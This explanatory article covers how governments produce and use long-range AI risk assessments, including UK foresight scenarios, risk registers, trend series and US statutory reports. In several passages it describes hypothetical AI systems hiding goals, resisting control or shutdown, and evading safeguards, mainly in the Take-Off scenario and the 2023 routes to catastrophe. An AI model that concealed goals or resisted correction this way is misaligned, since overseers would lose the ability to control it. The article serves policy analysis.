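# How official long-range AI risk assessments are published, received and acted on

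## What is an official long-range AI risk assessment, and who publishes one?

An official long-range AI risk assessment is a report on harm that artificial intelligence may cause years or decades from now, written, commissioned or mandated by a government, an armed force, a legislature or an intergovernmental body. Defence ministries, intelligence analysts, science advisers, emergency planners and panels of scientists produce these reports. Some deal only with AI, while others cover it in one of many chapters, alongside pandemics, climate change and war. They are mainly for officials and planners, though anyone can read the published versions.

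"Long-range" means beyond the current budget and electoral cycle, in practice about four to thirty years ahead. Much official writing on AI covers a shorter period. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* deliberately uses a near horizon because progress was fast and nobody agreed on how to measure it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, tests what existing models can do. When its first public report on those tests came out, the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described it as "not a prediction about the future".

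### Foresight, forecast and scenario

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform current decisions. British officials use the term slightly more narrowly. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* uses "futures" for systematic thinking about what may come, and "foresight" for applying particular tools to it. One tool is horizon scanning, a methodical search for threats and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. Another is the scenario, a coherent account of one possible future that planners use to test a plan, usually without giving the scenario a probability. A forecast, by contrast, is a prediction of what will happen by a given date, ideally with a probability.

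Foresight, a scenario and a forecast all appear in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For its foresight exercise, the office, which advises the Prime Minister and cabinet on science, picked six "critical uncertainties" about AI, including whether it will stay controllable, and combined different answers into five contrasting scenarios. In one of them, Take-Off, the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029. The United States and China race each other and neglect safety, and the AI systems turn out to have hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence, which they picked up in training. The key findings include a forecast that by 2030 AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" than they did in 2026. *AI Scenarios 2030* does not give a number for "likely".

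Anyone will be able to check that forecast in 2030. If the Take-Off scenario never happens, however, the office will not have been wrong, because it declined to estimate how likely each scenario was and expected the real future to mix elements of all five. Critics could fairly object that the scenario was inconsistent or that it left planners no better prepared.

Another reason not to read Take-Off as what the British government expects is that it leaves every new UK policy out of all five futures, so that departments can test their own policies against them. A scenario that ends badly is therefore one in which Britain did not respond, and Take-Off is meant to prompt a response.

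The office warns that the scenarios "are not predictions", but several of the key findings in the same document are cautiously worded forecasts. Others are weaker than forecasts. For example, the finding that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms" without government intervention is only a statement of possibility, with no date or probability, so it would be hard for any later event to show it wrong.

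### The main kinds of report

The longest-running kind is the trend series, which defence and intelligence staffs produce. The UK Ministry of Defence began its programme in 2001. The first public edition was *Strategic Trends* (2003), and the seventh edition was *Global Strategic Trends* (2024). The ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) writes the series and, according to the Government Office for Science's *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018), draws on other departments, partner nations, industry and universities. The American counterpart is *Global Trends*. The National Intelligence Council, the US intelligence community's centre for long-term analysis, published seven editions of it between 1997 and 2021.

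Scenario sets are newer and narrower. The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025, and replaced it in June 2026 because the technology, its funding and the geopolitics had changed.

A risk register is a government's list of risks, each scored for likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the external version of an internal assessment. Its planners score each risk on a reasonable worst case, the most severe version they still judge plausible enough to prepare for. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that they estimate the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents and natural hazards over five. Both periods are too short to count as long-range, and AI has no score of its own in the register. The government treats AI as a chronic risk,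 meaning a slow or continuing one rather than a single emergency. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers the 26 chronic risks separately and describes probabilistic scoring as less effective for them.

The register gives a future pandemic a 5 to 25 per cent likelihood and the top impact score. Neither document has a comparable figure for AI, so officials cannot use them to judge whether AI deserves more or less attention than a pandemic. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that a more extreme AI risk, loss of control, is covered in a separate list, the AI Risk Register of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

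Sometimes a legislature requires the assessment by law, as the US Congress did in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the act's definitions of existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and of global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress an assessment of both every ten years. The code's *Report required* section lists the contents, including expert estimates of the cumulative risk over thirty years, with likelihood and consequences given separately, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years. The Secretary must also consult experts on threats from emerging technologies.

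A department can meet such a duty by hiring experts. RAND, a research organisation that runs a federally funded centre for Homeland Security, wrote the department's first assessment under the act (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). The report is therefore both a statutory assessment and a commissioned expert report. It covers six hazards, including AI, and RAND summarised one of its findings as a forecast that global catastrophic risk appears likely to increase in the coming decade.

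The last kind is the international scientific synthesis, in which researchers from many countries review existing evidence for governments. The main one on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the 2026 edition involved over 100 specialists and more than 30 countries and international organisations.

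| Kind, with an example | Who orders it | Main readers | How far ahead | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence trend series: Ministry of Defence | The ministry | Defence planners, other departments, allies | About 30 years | No; it sets out context and implications |
| Intelligence trend series: National Intelligence Council | The council | A new administration, and the public | About 20 years | No |
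| Scenario set: Government Office for Science | The office, working with AISI and DSIT | Policy teams across government | To 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | No |
| Risk register: UK Government | The Cabinet Office | Emergency planners, businesses, voluntary bodies | Two or five years; up to 20 and beyond for chronic risks | Advice on preparing, and examples of mitigation |
| Statutory assessment: U.S. Code | Congress | Four congressional committees | 30 years, with a 10-year forecast | Yes, mainly on how to assess the risk |
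| Commissioned expert report: Van Abel and colleagues | A department | The department, and here Congress | As the client sets; here 30 years | As the client asks |
| International synthesis: Trowers & Hamlins on the 2026 edition | Governments jointly | Decision-makers in many countries | Mostly present evidence, with some scenarios and forecasts | No specific recommendations |

The American statute allows the widest range of recommendations in the table, but that range is still limited. Congress asked for proposals on how the government might assess these risks better, and for recommendations on legislation "to support the evaluation and assessment" of them. It did not explicitly ask for laws that would make a catastrophe less likely, though a catch-all clause lets the Secretary add other matters. Professional norms restrict the intelligence council's analysts, who write that they do not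 advocate policy positions. The Diplomatic Courier's *Global Trends 2040* describes the whole US intelligence community as barred from doing so.

### What "not a statement of policy" means

The 2026 AI scenarios open with the line "This is not a statement of policy", and the Ministry of Defence has put a similar sentence in its trend reports since 2003. This disclaimer means that ministers have not adopted the contents as the government's position. The scenarios do not commit ministers to anything or require any department to spend money or draft a law.

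A report that carries this disclaimer can still be official and have an institution behind it, and the government may still plan to use it. *Global Strategic Trends* (2018), the sixth edition in the Ministry of Defence's series, states immediately after the disclaimer that the findings represent the view of DCDC. In 2003 the Ministry of Defence told readers, on the same page as the disclaimer, that it would draw on the work for a defence white paper due that summer.

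Disclaimers in these assessments vary in how much they disown. The National Intelligence Council said in 2021 that its report was neither US policy nor the "official, coordinated view" of the intelligence community, so a reader cannot assume that the other agencies agreed with it. The British analysis of chronic risks has a much narrower disclaimer. The UK Government warned only that the mitigations it lists as examples "may not represent current government policy". The description of the risks is the government's own, and a cabinet minister, Pat McFadden, signed one of the forewords. The British government as a whole has therefore recognised an AI arms race as a possibility, while Take-Off is backed only by the Government Office for Science, whose chief adviser signed the foreword, and the bodies that helped.

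People read both too much and too little into these documents. Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom* entry on the first AI scenarios, in a database that tracks regulation, describes them as "guidelines for policymakers" that include recommendations on governance structures. This makes an exercise in imagining futures look like a step towards creating a regulator. Other readers see the disclaimer and conclude that the government has said nothing.

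### Noticed, believed, acted on

People may notice a report, believe it and act on it, but none of these guarantees the next. Reception covers noticing and believing. A report has influence when officials or legislators make a decision they would not have made, or not at that time, without it. A reviewer of the 2021 *Global Trends*, quoted in the online magazine Impakter, treated reception and influence separately. He thought the challenge would be to get senior policymakers' attention at all, and he also urged the Biden administration to commission a government-wide response.

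Publishers often claim that their assessments have influence, but the evidence they offer usually falls short of showing it. The Government Office for Science states that departments have used its first AI scenarios to stress-test policies. The Ministry of Defence (2014) wrote that past editions of its series had informed the national security strategy. Both claims may well be true, but neither publisher names a decision that changed as a result, so outsiders can't check them.

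Three tests help to fill that gap: whether the decision cites the report, whether it matches the report's content, and whether it was already planned. Each is weak alone. Officials can cite a report to support a choice made months before, and a minister can act on a briefing without naming the study behind it. A match may only show that the report's authors and the decision-makers had read the same news coverage.

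A case from Congress illustrates the tests. *Senate Report 117-254*, a U.S. Senate committee report on preparing for catastrophic events, cites the 2021 *Global Trends* for the view that technology both creates and reduces existential risk. The same Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which addresses a similar concern. The match is loose, though, because the intelligence council recommended no law, and the Senate report also cites the Global Challenges Foundation on the same page. The citation doesn't show whether the senators would have gone ahead without *Global Trends*.

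The question about prior plans is often the most useful of the three, and the easiest to forget. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* page presents the seventh edition as important evidence for a "recently announced" Strategic Defence Review. The government had already decided to hold the review, so the report could shape its content but cannot be credited with prompting it.

The words "or not then" in the definition of influence matter because influence depends heavily on timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon described problems, proposals and politics as three mostly separate streams. They occasionally meet, when people recognise a problem, somebody has a proposal ready and there is the political will to act. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. A risk assessment can describe the problem and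 sometimes supply the proposal, but it can rarely create the political will, so a sound report may go unused for years until an accident or an election opens the window.

Some opportunities to influence policy come at predictable times, and publishers can plan their assessments around them. The National Intelligence Council wrote *Global Trends* for the first months of an administration, when officials are drafting a national security strategy and have not yet settled their views. In the American statute, Congress instead set fixed deadlines, the first in December 2023 and the next ten years later, regardless of how AI develops in between.

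## How are these assessments made?

The two British methods that matter most for AI are the one the Government Office for Science uses for its scenarios and the one the Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, uses for the National Risk Register. Neither was designed to compare an AI catastrophe with a pandemic or a flood, so readers who want to make that comparison need to know how each method works.

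### From 32 possible futures to five

The Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios quickly so that they could inform the government summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Over 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method, which had four stages.

Staff and experts began by listing 27 narrow uncertainties, such as whether AI systems will be able to improve themselves and whether computing power will run short. They grouped these into five broad ones: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

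They then gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 possible futures. For capability, the low extreme is AI that improves gradually and waits for instructions, and the high extreme is AI that can act without human input, set its own goals and improve itself. The office called these pairs an "unrealistically binary simplification", but needed them to keep the number of futures manageable.

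In the third stage, the team narrowed down the 32 futures using morphological analysis, a technique for finding out which values of several variables can plausibly occur together. It compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent. Ruling out a single pair of outcomes removes eight futures, a quarter of the total, because the other three uncertainties have two possible outcomes each. If the team had decided that very capable AI could not coexist with low use, for example, it would have lost the future that became Unpredictable Advanced AI, one of the final five.

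Experts voted to narrow the thirteen remaining futures to five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". They did not vote on likelihood, so the five chosen are not necessarily the most probable.

In the last stage, the office wrote a full story for each scenario and replaced the crude extremes with scores from 1 to 5. In AI Disappoints, for instance, capability scores 1 and safety scores 4. Global cooperation scores no higher than 3 in any of the five scenarios, so a department whose policy depended on strong international agreement had no scenario in which to see it work well. This limit probably results from the office's decision to leave out any largely benign future, which it made because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action.

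The office admitted that it may have missed evidence or perspectives because it worked in haste, and that parts of the work might soon become outdated. It also commissioned research into what members of the public thought of the scenarios, but acknowledged that this research was smaller and quicker than it would have liked.

### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science kept the basic structure for the June 2026 edition. After comments from peer reviewers, it separated job losses from adoption, because how widely people use AI is distinct from how AI affects employment. This brought the number of uncertainties to six: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

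Each now has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends are plausible outcomes for 2030, not absolute limits. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026. In Slow Burn, which has that score, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Some malicious use remains even at a security score of 5.

Scoring the uncertainties separately helps show where harm comes from. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but in Slow Burn defences generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, which scores 5 for distribution, many more companies and countries have systems close to the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Since the technology is about equally powerful in both, the difference in harm comes mostly from who has it and how well others can defend against it.

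Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, far too many for a panel to check one by one. The office states that it used the same methodology as in 2023, but it describes the update as revising the scales, rewriting the evidence and keeping many of the old themes, with workshops and peer review. It does not describe a second round of elimination and voting. The 2023 vote, held when the best systems were much weaker, therefore seems to have strongly influenced which futures are in the 2026 set.

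The office added one scenario with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, the economy booms, people stay involved in most tasks, and allied countries agree on safety standards.

The office also lists limitations of the new set of scenarios. The most important for planners is that the scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used. The office accepts that AI could become more capable without being more widely used, for example if law, culture or restricted access held adoption back, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. A department that plans for unemployment would need to add that case itself.

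### No probabilities and no British policy

The office doesn't assign likelihoods to its scenarios. It argues that AI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that more data or calculation cannot resolve this. Probabilities would also be awkward because the scenarios overlap and it's unclear what event a percentage would refer to.

This is reasonable if the aim is to find policies that would work in every future. The Government Office for Science's first edition listed "low regret" areas, including AI skills and international collaboration, that looked useful across its scenarios. A minister can support these without knowing how likely each scenario is.

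Readers cannot tell from the scenarios how likely each one is, which matters when a measure would be valuable in one and a waste of money in the other four. For example, a system to shut down data centres in an emergency might be worth a great deal in Take-Off, where AI systems secretly resist control, and very little in Slow Burn. If Take-Off has a one in three chance of happening, the case for paying for the system is strong. At one in a thousand it is much weaker, although a large enough catastrophe might still justify the cost. Some readers will assume the five scenarios are equally likely, which the office never claimed. Others will use their own estimates, so two departments could start from the same scenarios and reach opposite priorities.

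Leaving out UK policy lets officials run a scenario with and without a new regulator, for example, and compare the results. But it also makes the scenarios less useful for setting priorities. To decide whether the next million pounds should go to AI safety or flood defences, a Treasury official would want to know how much harm would remain after the measures already planned. None of the five scenarios shows this, because none includes those measures. The office wrote in the first edition that it was implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

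The assumption is also hard to apply consistently. Augmented Growth depends on allies agreeing on safety standards, and it's difficult to imagine them doing so without some British involvement.

### How the register scores an emergency

The Cabinet Office's method starts with a list of emergencies, and officials consult experts inside and outside government about what belongs on it. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that each risk then goes to a lead government department, the one that deals with that subject day to day. The department assesses likelihood and impact, and a panel of technical and scientific experts under an independent chair reviews the work. The 2026 edition has 95 entries, including eight linked scenarios.

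The department scores the reasonable worst case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published earlier internal guidance explaining that, without a common standard, officials might compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. Under that guidance, the scenario was meant to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent. In the current edition, the UK Government assumes that a river flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off essential services for several weeks. For a pandemic, it assumes that up to half the population has symptoms.

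Likelihood is the chance that this scenario happens at least once during the assessment period, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, a page from the 2023 edition. The current guide from the UK Government has five bands:

| Band | Chance during the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Assessors also score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, security and the environment, and base the score mainly on the most severe consequences.

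A danger of planning around one scenario is that the emergency may take a different form. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that its pandemic scenario before Covid-19 was based on influenza. It has since broadened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. It also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disruption to essential services.

Another possible objection is that departments score risks that they also have to manage. A department might understate a risk to avoid criticism, or overstate it to win funding. The expert panels are the government's main safeguard. The UK Government says it draws panel members from industry, charities, academia and local bodies as well as government, partly to avoid groupthink.

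### How the assessment period changes the score

Officials estimate the likelihood of attacks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats can change faster. The length of the period affects the scores a lot. If a risk has the same chance *p* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An event with a constant 1% chance of happening each year has a 4.9% chance of happening within five years and a 22% chance within 25. The longer period alone moves the risk from band 3 to band 4. Over 30 years, the period that the US Congress chose for its own assessment of catastrophic risk, the chance is 26%, which is in the top band.

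The following figures are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and are not estimates of any real risk.

| Chance in each year | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% throughout | 0.6% (band 2) | 1.5% (band 3) | 7.2% (band 4) |
| 1% throughout | 2.0% (band 3) | 4.9% (band 3) | 22% (band 4) |
| 0.05% for five years, then 2% | 0.1% (band 1) | 0.25% (band 2) | 33% (band 5) |

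Each band's upper limit is five times that of the band below. A small constant risk is almost five times as likely to occur over a period five times as long, so it usually moves up by about one band.

As the 0.3% row shows, an attack with that yearly chance would be in band 2, because officials assess attacks over two years, while an equally likely accident would be in band 3. The guide presents its standard scales as a way to compare different threats accurately, but readers need to convert the figures to yearly chances first. For example, the register's 5 to 25% chance of a pandemic over five years is equivalent to a constant chance of roughly 1 to 5.6% a year.

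The last row is closest to how many people think about advanced AI, as a small danger now that grows as the systems improve. Over five years it looks minor, but over 25 it is more likely than anything in the first four bands. An emergency planner deciding what to stockpile this year is right to use the five-year period, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to start a ten-year research programme or negotiate a treaty.

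The Ministry of Defence does look that far ahead in its trend series. The ministry's analysts start from changes already under way and consider where those could lead over about thirty years. They describe the future strategic setting for defence planners rather than scoring emergencies as the register does. This makes the series better suited to slow developments, but it doesn't provide the long-range likelihoods that the register lacks.

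### AI as a chronic risk

The register scores only acute risks, which are separate events that need an emergency response. AI is classed as a chronic risk, so it can affect the scores only indirectly. At every update, the UK Government requires the owner of each acute risk to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, interact with it or make it worse. If AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch, the department that owns the cyber risk should take that into account. But the final score for a cyber attack doesn't show how much of it is due to AI, and nobody can add up AI's contribution across the register from the scores alone. An AI danger unlike any existing entry has no score to change. The clearest case is loss of control, which the government leaves to DSIT's AI Risk Register.

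The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) covered all chronic risks in about three pages of its chapter on method. When it was published, James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, praised the government's commitment to preparedness but stressed the need to identify and address chronic risks, including those from AI (IBTimes UK, *UK government launches National Risk Register to bolster energy security and resilience*). In July 2025, the government published a separate document on these risks, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

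The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed a new method for the assessment. For each of the 26 risks, they gathered evidence and asked experts to challenge it. They used existing government scenarios to look ahead, or held workshops where none existed. They then mapped how the risks affect one another.

The UK Government devotes four pages of the analysis to AI, mainly the most advanced general systems. Its concerns include biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and an arms race between countries. A diagram links AI to seven other risks. The two acute ones are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, the latter because advanced AI might help someone design a bioweapon. The chapter does not mention loss of control, even though the Government Office for Science had included controllability among its uncertainties in 2023.

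The analysis gives no scores, so the closest thing to a ranking is a count of the connections between risks. Challenges to international institutions directly affect the largest number of other risks, and threats from hostile states have the most connections overall. The analysis does not single out AI as one of the most connected risks. That indicates little about how dangerous AI is, because the count gives a link to bioweapons no more weight than a link to fraud.

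The stated reason for the lack of scores is that chronic risks are systemic and enduring. This is persuasive for some effects of AI. A gradual decline in entry-level jobs has no start date, so it would be odd to ask for the chance that it "happens" in the next five years. The argument is less persuasive for the sudden disasters that AI might cause. An AI system escaping human control and damaging the power grid would be an event with a date, and planners could write a reasonable worst case for it, however uncertain its likelihood. AI could have a chronic entry for its slow effects and acute entries for its sudden ones. Climate change is already treated much like this, as a chronic risk whose heatwaves and floods have scores in the register.

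The classification also affects what departments must do. According to the Cabinet Office, the lead department for an acute risk must make sure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery are in place. It also has a specific scenario to plan against. The AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis names no lead department and sets no standard of preparedness. It does list examples of work already under way, such as AISI and a laboratory for AI security research.

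Responsibility for AI policy is spread across departments. DSIT has its own AI risk register, and the owners of cyber and biological risks are supposed to take AI into account. The Chronic Risks Analysis doesn't give these departments a common AI emergency to prepare for. Instead, the UK Government offers a voluntary workshop exercise in which organisations pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, imagine how they might combine, and trace the consequences from one year ahead to twenty or more. In the worked example, AI-designed ransomware spreads while firms can't find enough skilled staff to defend themselves.

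The timetable is also slow for a fast-moving subject. The analysis's figure for the growth of AI computing power, a doubling every three to four months, comes from a review published in 2023. Ministers plan to publish the next edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

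## What have they said about AI, and how accurate have they been?

For most of the 2010s, official long-range reports discussed AI mainly in terms of robots and jobs. American reports in 2016 and 2017 raised the idea that AI might threaten humanity but mostly set it aside. British officials did not plainly describe existential harm from AI as a possibility until 2026.

### From robots to existential risk

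The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends (fourth edition)* (2010) does not mention AI in its summary, which lists climate change, inequality, population growth, scarce resources and the shifting balance of power as forces that would shape the world to 2040. The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) covers robotics and self-driving vehicles under automation and manufacturing, alongside 3D printing. It also lists eight "black swans", unlikely events that could upset its projections. These include a severe pandemic and a solar storm, but none involves AI.

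The Ministry of Defence gave automation its own chapter in 2014. Its analysts expected robots to be as common by 2045 as computers were in 2014, and to take on skilled work as well as work that is dirty, dull or dangerous. They thought this could eventually cause mass unemployment and unrest. Governments might pass laws to reserve some jobs for people, but the analysts were not sure these could withstand market forces. In warfare, they expected western countries to leave military decisions to people for ethical reasons, and warned that others might accept less accountability in return for speed. Both dangers came from how employers or enemies would use machines that worked as intended.

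The National Intelligence Council's *Paradox of Progress* (2017) similarly warned that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust, and might close off the usual route by which poor countries develop.

By 2018, the Ministry of Defence was treating AI as a subject in its own right and no longer only as a question about jobs. "Harnessing artificial intelligence" came first on its list of 16 areas with great potential for "profound change to humanity", and automation and the workforce had a separate entry. City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends for security* quotes a warning, apparently from the 2018 edition, that rogue actors could use AI maliciously. In its 2024 edition, which extended the series to 2055, the ministry made technological advance one of six drivers of global change.

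The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, went further. Most of its discussion of AI concerned familiar subjects such as work, data and warfare, but a short passage on existential risk listed "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. The report described such events as improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. It also cautioned that the timelines of new technologies "remain uncertain", and did not indicate when runaway AI might become a practical concern or what signs to look for.

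### Reports that set the danger aside

Two American reports had already considered the most extreme risks from AI and advised the government not to give them much weight. The first was *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy. The council agreed with the prevailing view among private-sector experts that "General AI", a system that would match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

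The council reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the worries were justified. It said the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI was already causing, and fund research into longer-term ones. It also recommended that officials watch for milestones in AI and report them to senior leaders, which would have helped the government notice if the expected timing was wrong.

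This is a good argument if general AI is a long way off and the remedies for present and future problems are nearly the same. The second condition is doubtful. Better privacy rules would do little to stop an AI system that conceals what it can do. An international agreement to limit the automation of AI research would make sense only to someone who thought the extreme risk was real, and it could take many years to negotiate. A government that waits until the danger is close may have too little time for such slow measures.

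JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, was more dismissive. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD* (2017) said that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat from AI uninformed at best. JASON argued that these claims came from one small area of research, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and did not match where AI was advancing fastest. It advised the Defense Department to keep its spending on AGI modest.

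JASON took some nearer-term problems seriously, warning that engineers had no good way to verify how deep learning systems would behave, which matters a great deal in a weapon. Deep learning, then the fastest-advancing part of AI, trains large networks of simple computing units on data.

JASON's case was weakest where it separated deep learning from AGI. The most general systems since then have come from deep learning. Researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, in June 2017, five months after the JASON report. By 2026, as the Government Office for Science noted, the leading AI companies were explicitly aiming for AGI and had invested billions in it. JASON had described the research of its time reasonably well, but its conclusion depended on deep learning and AGI remaining separate fields.

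Britain's Government Office for Science made the same argument as the White House seven years later. Its *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2025) dates from October 2023, although the final version came out in April 2025. The office advised that work on today's risks was likely to be good preparation for some future ones, and that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear present ones "would be inefficient".

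The word "some" makes this more careful than the American version. The same paper also includes evidence that the remedies differ. The measures the office thought might keep future systems under control included tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down, and safeguards against a model evading its limits. Few of the problems AI was causing in 2023 would have led anyone to build these measures, and the office described the technical approaches needed as "currently not well developed".

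### From "insufficient evidence to rule out" to "potentially even existential"

In 2023, the Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models, could pose an existential threat. It added that many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, the systems would have to outpace the measures meant to contain them, gain control of critical systems such as weapons or finance, and avoid being switched off.

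The office then described three broad routes to catastrophe. In the first, a highly independent system harms people as it pursues its goals and resists correction. In the second, one company gains such a lead that its model underlies many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. In the third, people gradually hand critical systems over to AI until they depend on it without fully understanding it and cannot go back.

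Only the first route requires an AI system that resists being switched off. In the third, people could still have an off switch but be unable to use it because hospitals or power grids would stop working. Experts who doubt that an AI system would ever resist shutdown have therefore addressed only the first route. They could still argue, with some reason, that such dependence would build up slowly enough for governments to notice.

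By June 2026, the Government Office for Science had listed among its key findings that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. This is logically close to the earlier finding that such harms could not be ruled out. Both statements would be true even if the chance were one in a million.

Between 2023 and 2026, the office's emphasis changed more than its reasoning. It states the 2026 finding without the view of many experts that such an outcome is highly unlikely, and adds that AI could do significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements". The scenarios changed in the same direction. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the most alarming of the 2023 scenarios, evaluators can't tell whether a powerful system is hiding something from them. In Take-Off, its 2026 counterpart, the system is hiding its goals and already controls critical infrastructure.

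The office gave two main reasons for revising its view of the risks. AI systems could work alone for much longer than before, and in 2025 the developer Anthropic had found that its own systems could substantially raise the risk of severe misuse. This is good evidence that AI had become more capable and more useful to criminals, but weaker evidence that it would pursue hidden goals, the subject of Take-Off.

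Because neither paper gives a probability, readers cannot tell how far official opinion moved. The wording would fit a rise from 0.1% to 1% or one from 1% to 20%.

### Five statements checked against 2026

Most statements about AI in these reports are too vague to check. For example, the Ministry of Defence wrote in 2014 that it was "even possible" that robots would take on combat roles by 2045, a claim that no outcome could disprove. The five statements below are more definite.

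| Statement | When due | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, 2014: it is difficult to envisage machines developing new ideas | By 2045 | Already wrong in some fields |
| White House council, 2016: general AI is at least decades away | 2036 at the earliest | Still open, but in doubt |
| Government Office for Science, 2023: a few more firms are likely to join the frontier, perhaps including Amazon and Apple | April 2025 | Right about newcomers, but did not name DeepSeek |
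| Government Office for Science, 2023: most experts consulted think open-source models will not catch up with the leaders | No date | Holding so far |
| Government Office for Science, 2023: demand for high-quality text may exceed supply, which could slow progress | 2026 | No general slowdown |

In a 2014 chapter on education, the Ministry of Defence thought schools might come to concentrate on the few things machines could not do well by 2045, such as developing new ideas, interacting with empathy and taking responsibility. By 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, specialised AI had already enabled scientific breakthroughs, and general systems beat experts with doctorates on some open-ended science questions. The office's low-end expectation for 2030 is AI that struggles to produce new insights. Taking responsibility is different, because it depends on law and on whom people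 are willing to blame.

The ministry's analysts also contradicted themselves. They expected that by 2045 callers would be unable to tell a virtual telephone operator from a human one, but a few lines later they predicted that jobs requiring even the appearance of emotion would probably stay with people. A virtual operator would have to appear sympathetic to pass for human with an upset customer.

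It is too early to say that the White House council was wrong in 2016 to put general AI "at least decades" away. That means twenty years or more, and only ten have passed. People also disagree about what would count as general AI. But in Take-Off, a scenario the Government Office for Science considers plausible, AI overtakes experts in 2029, thirteen years after the council wrote. The council's advice to ignore superintelligence in current policy was based on having much longer than that.

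The statement about newcomers was correct but misleading. In October 2023, the Government Office for Science named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as leading developers, and Amazon and Apple as possible entrants within 18 months. It named no Chinese company. Fifteen months later, the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system that the office said had cost a fraction of what Western competitors spent. In 2026, the office wrote that China had since taken the lead in open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, and that America no longer had an uncontested lead.

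Most experts consulted in 2023 also doubted that open models would catch up with the best closed ones, reasoning that others could not match the leaders' money and computing power. The office noted that cheaper methods could change this. The experts' forecast still held in June 2026, when the office treated a much narrower gap as one possible future for 2030.

AI continued to improve quickly, whether or not good text ran short. Until mid-2024, the gains came mainly from using more data and computing power in the first stage of training. Since then, they have come mostly from later stages of training and from letting models work through a problem before answering. In 2023 the office had not treated a text shortage as a fixed limit, and had mentioned artificially generated data and unused non-text data as possible ways around it.

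Five selected statements cannot give a success rate, but in the clearest errors, officials expected AI to be less capable, or its progress more constrained, than it turned out to be. Some of the experts behind the 2023 paper erred the other way, expecting the first AGI as early as 2025, which passed without any agreement that AGI had arrived. Other estimates extended to 2070 or to never, and a range that wide can hardly be wrong but is little help in deciding when to prepare.

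### A trend that outran the annex

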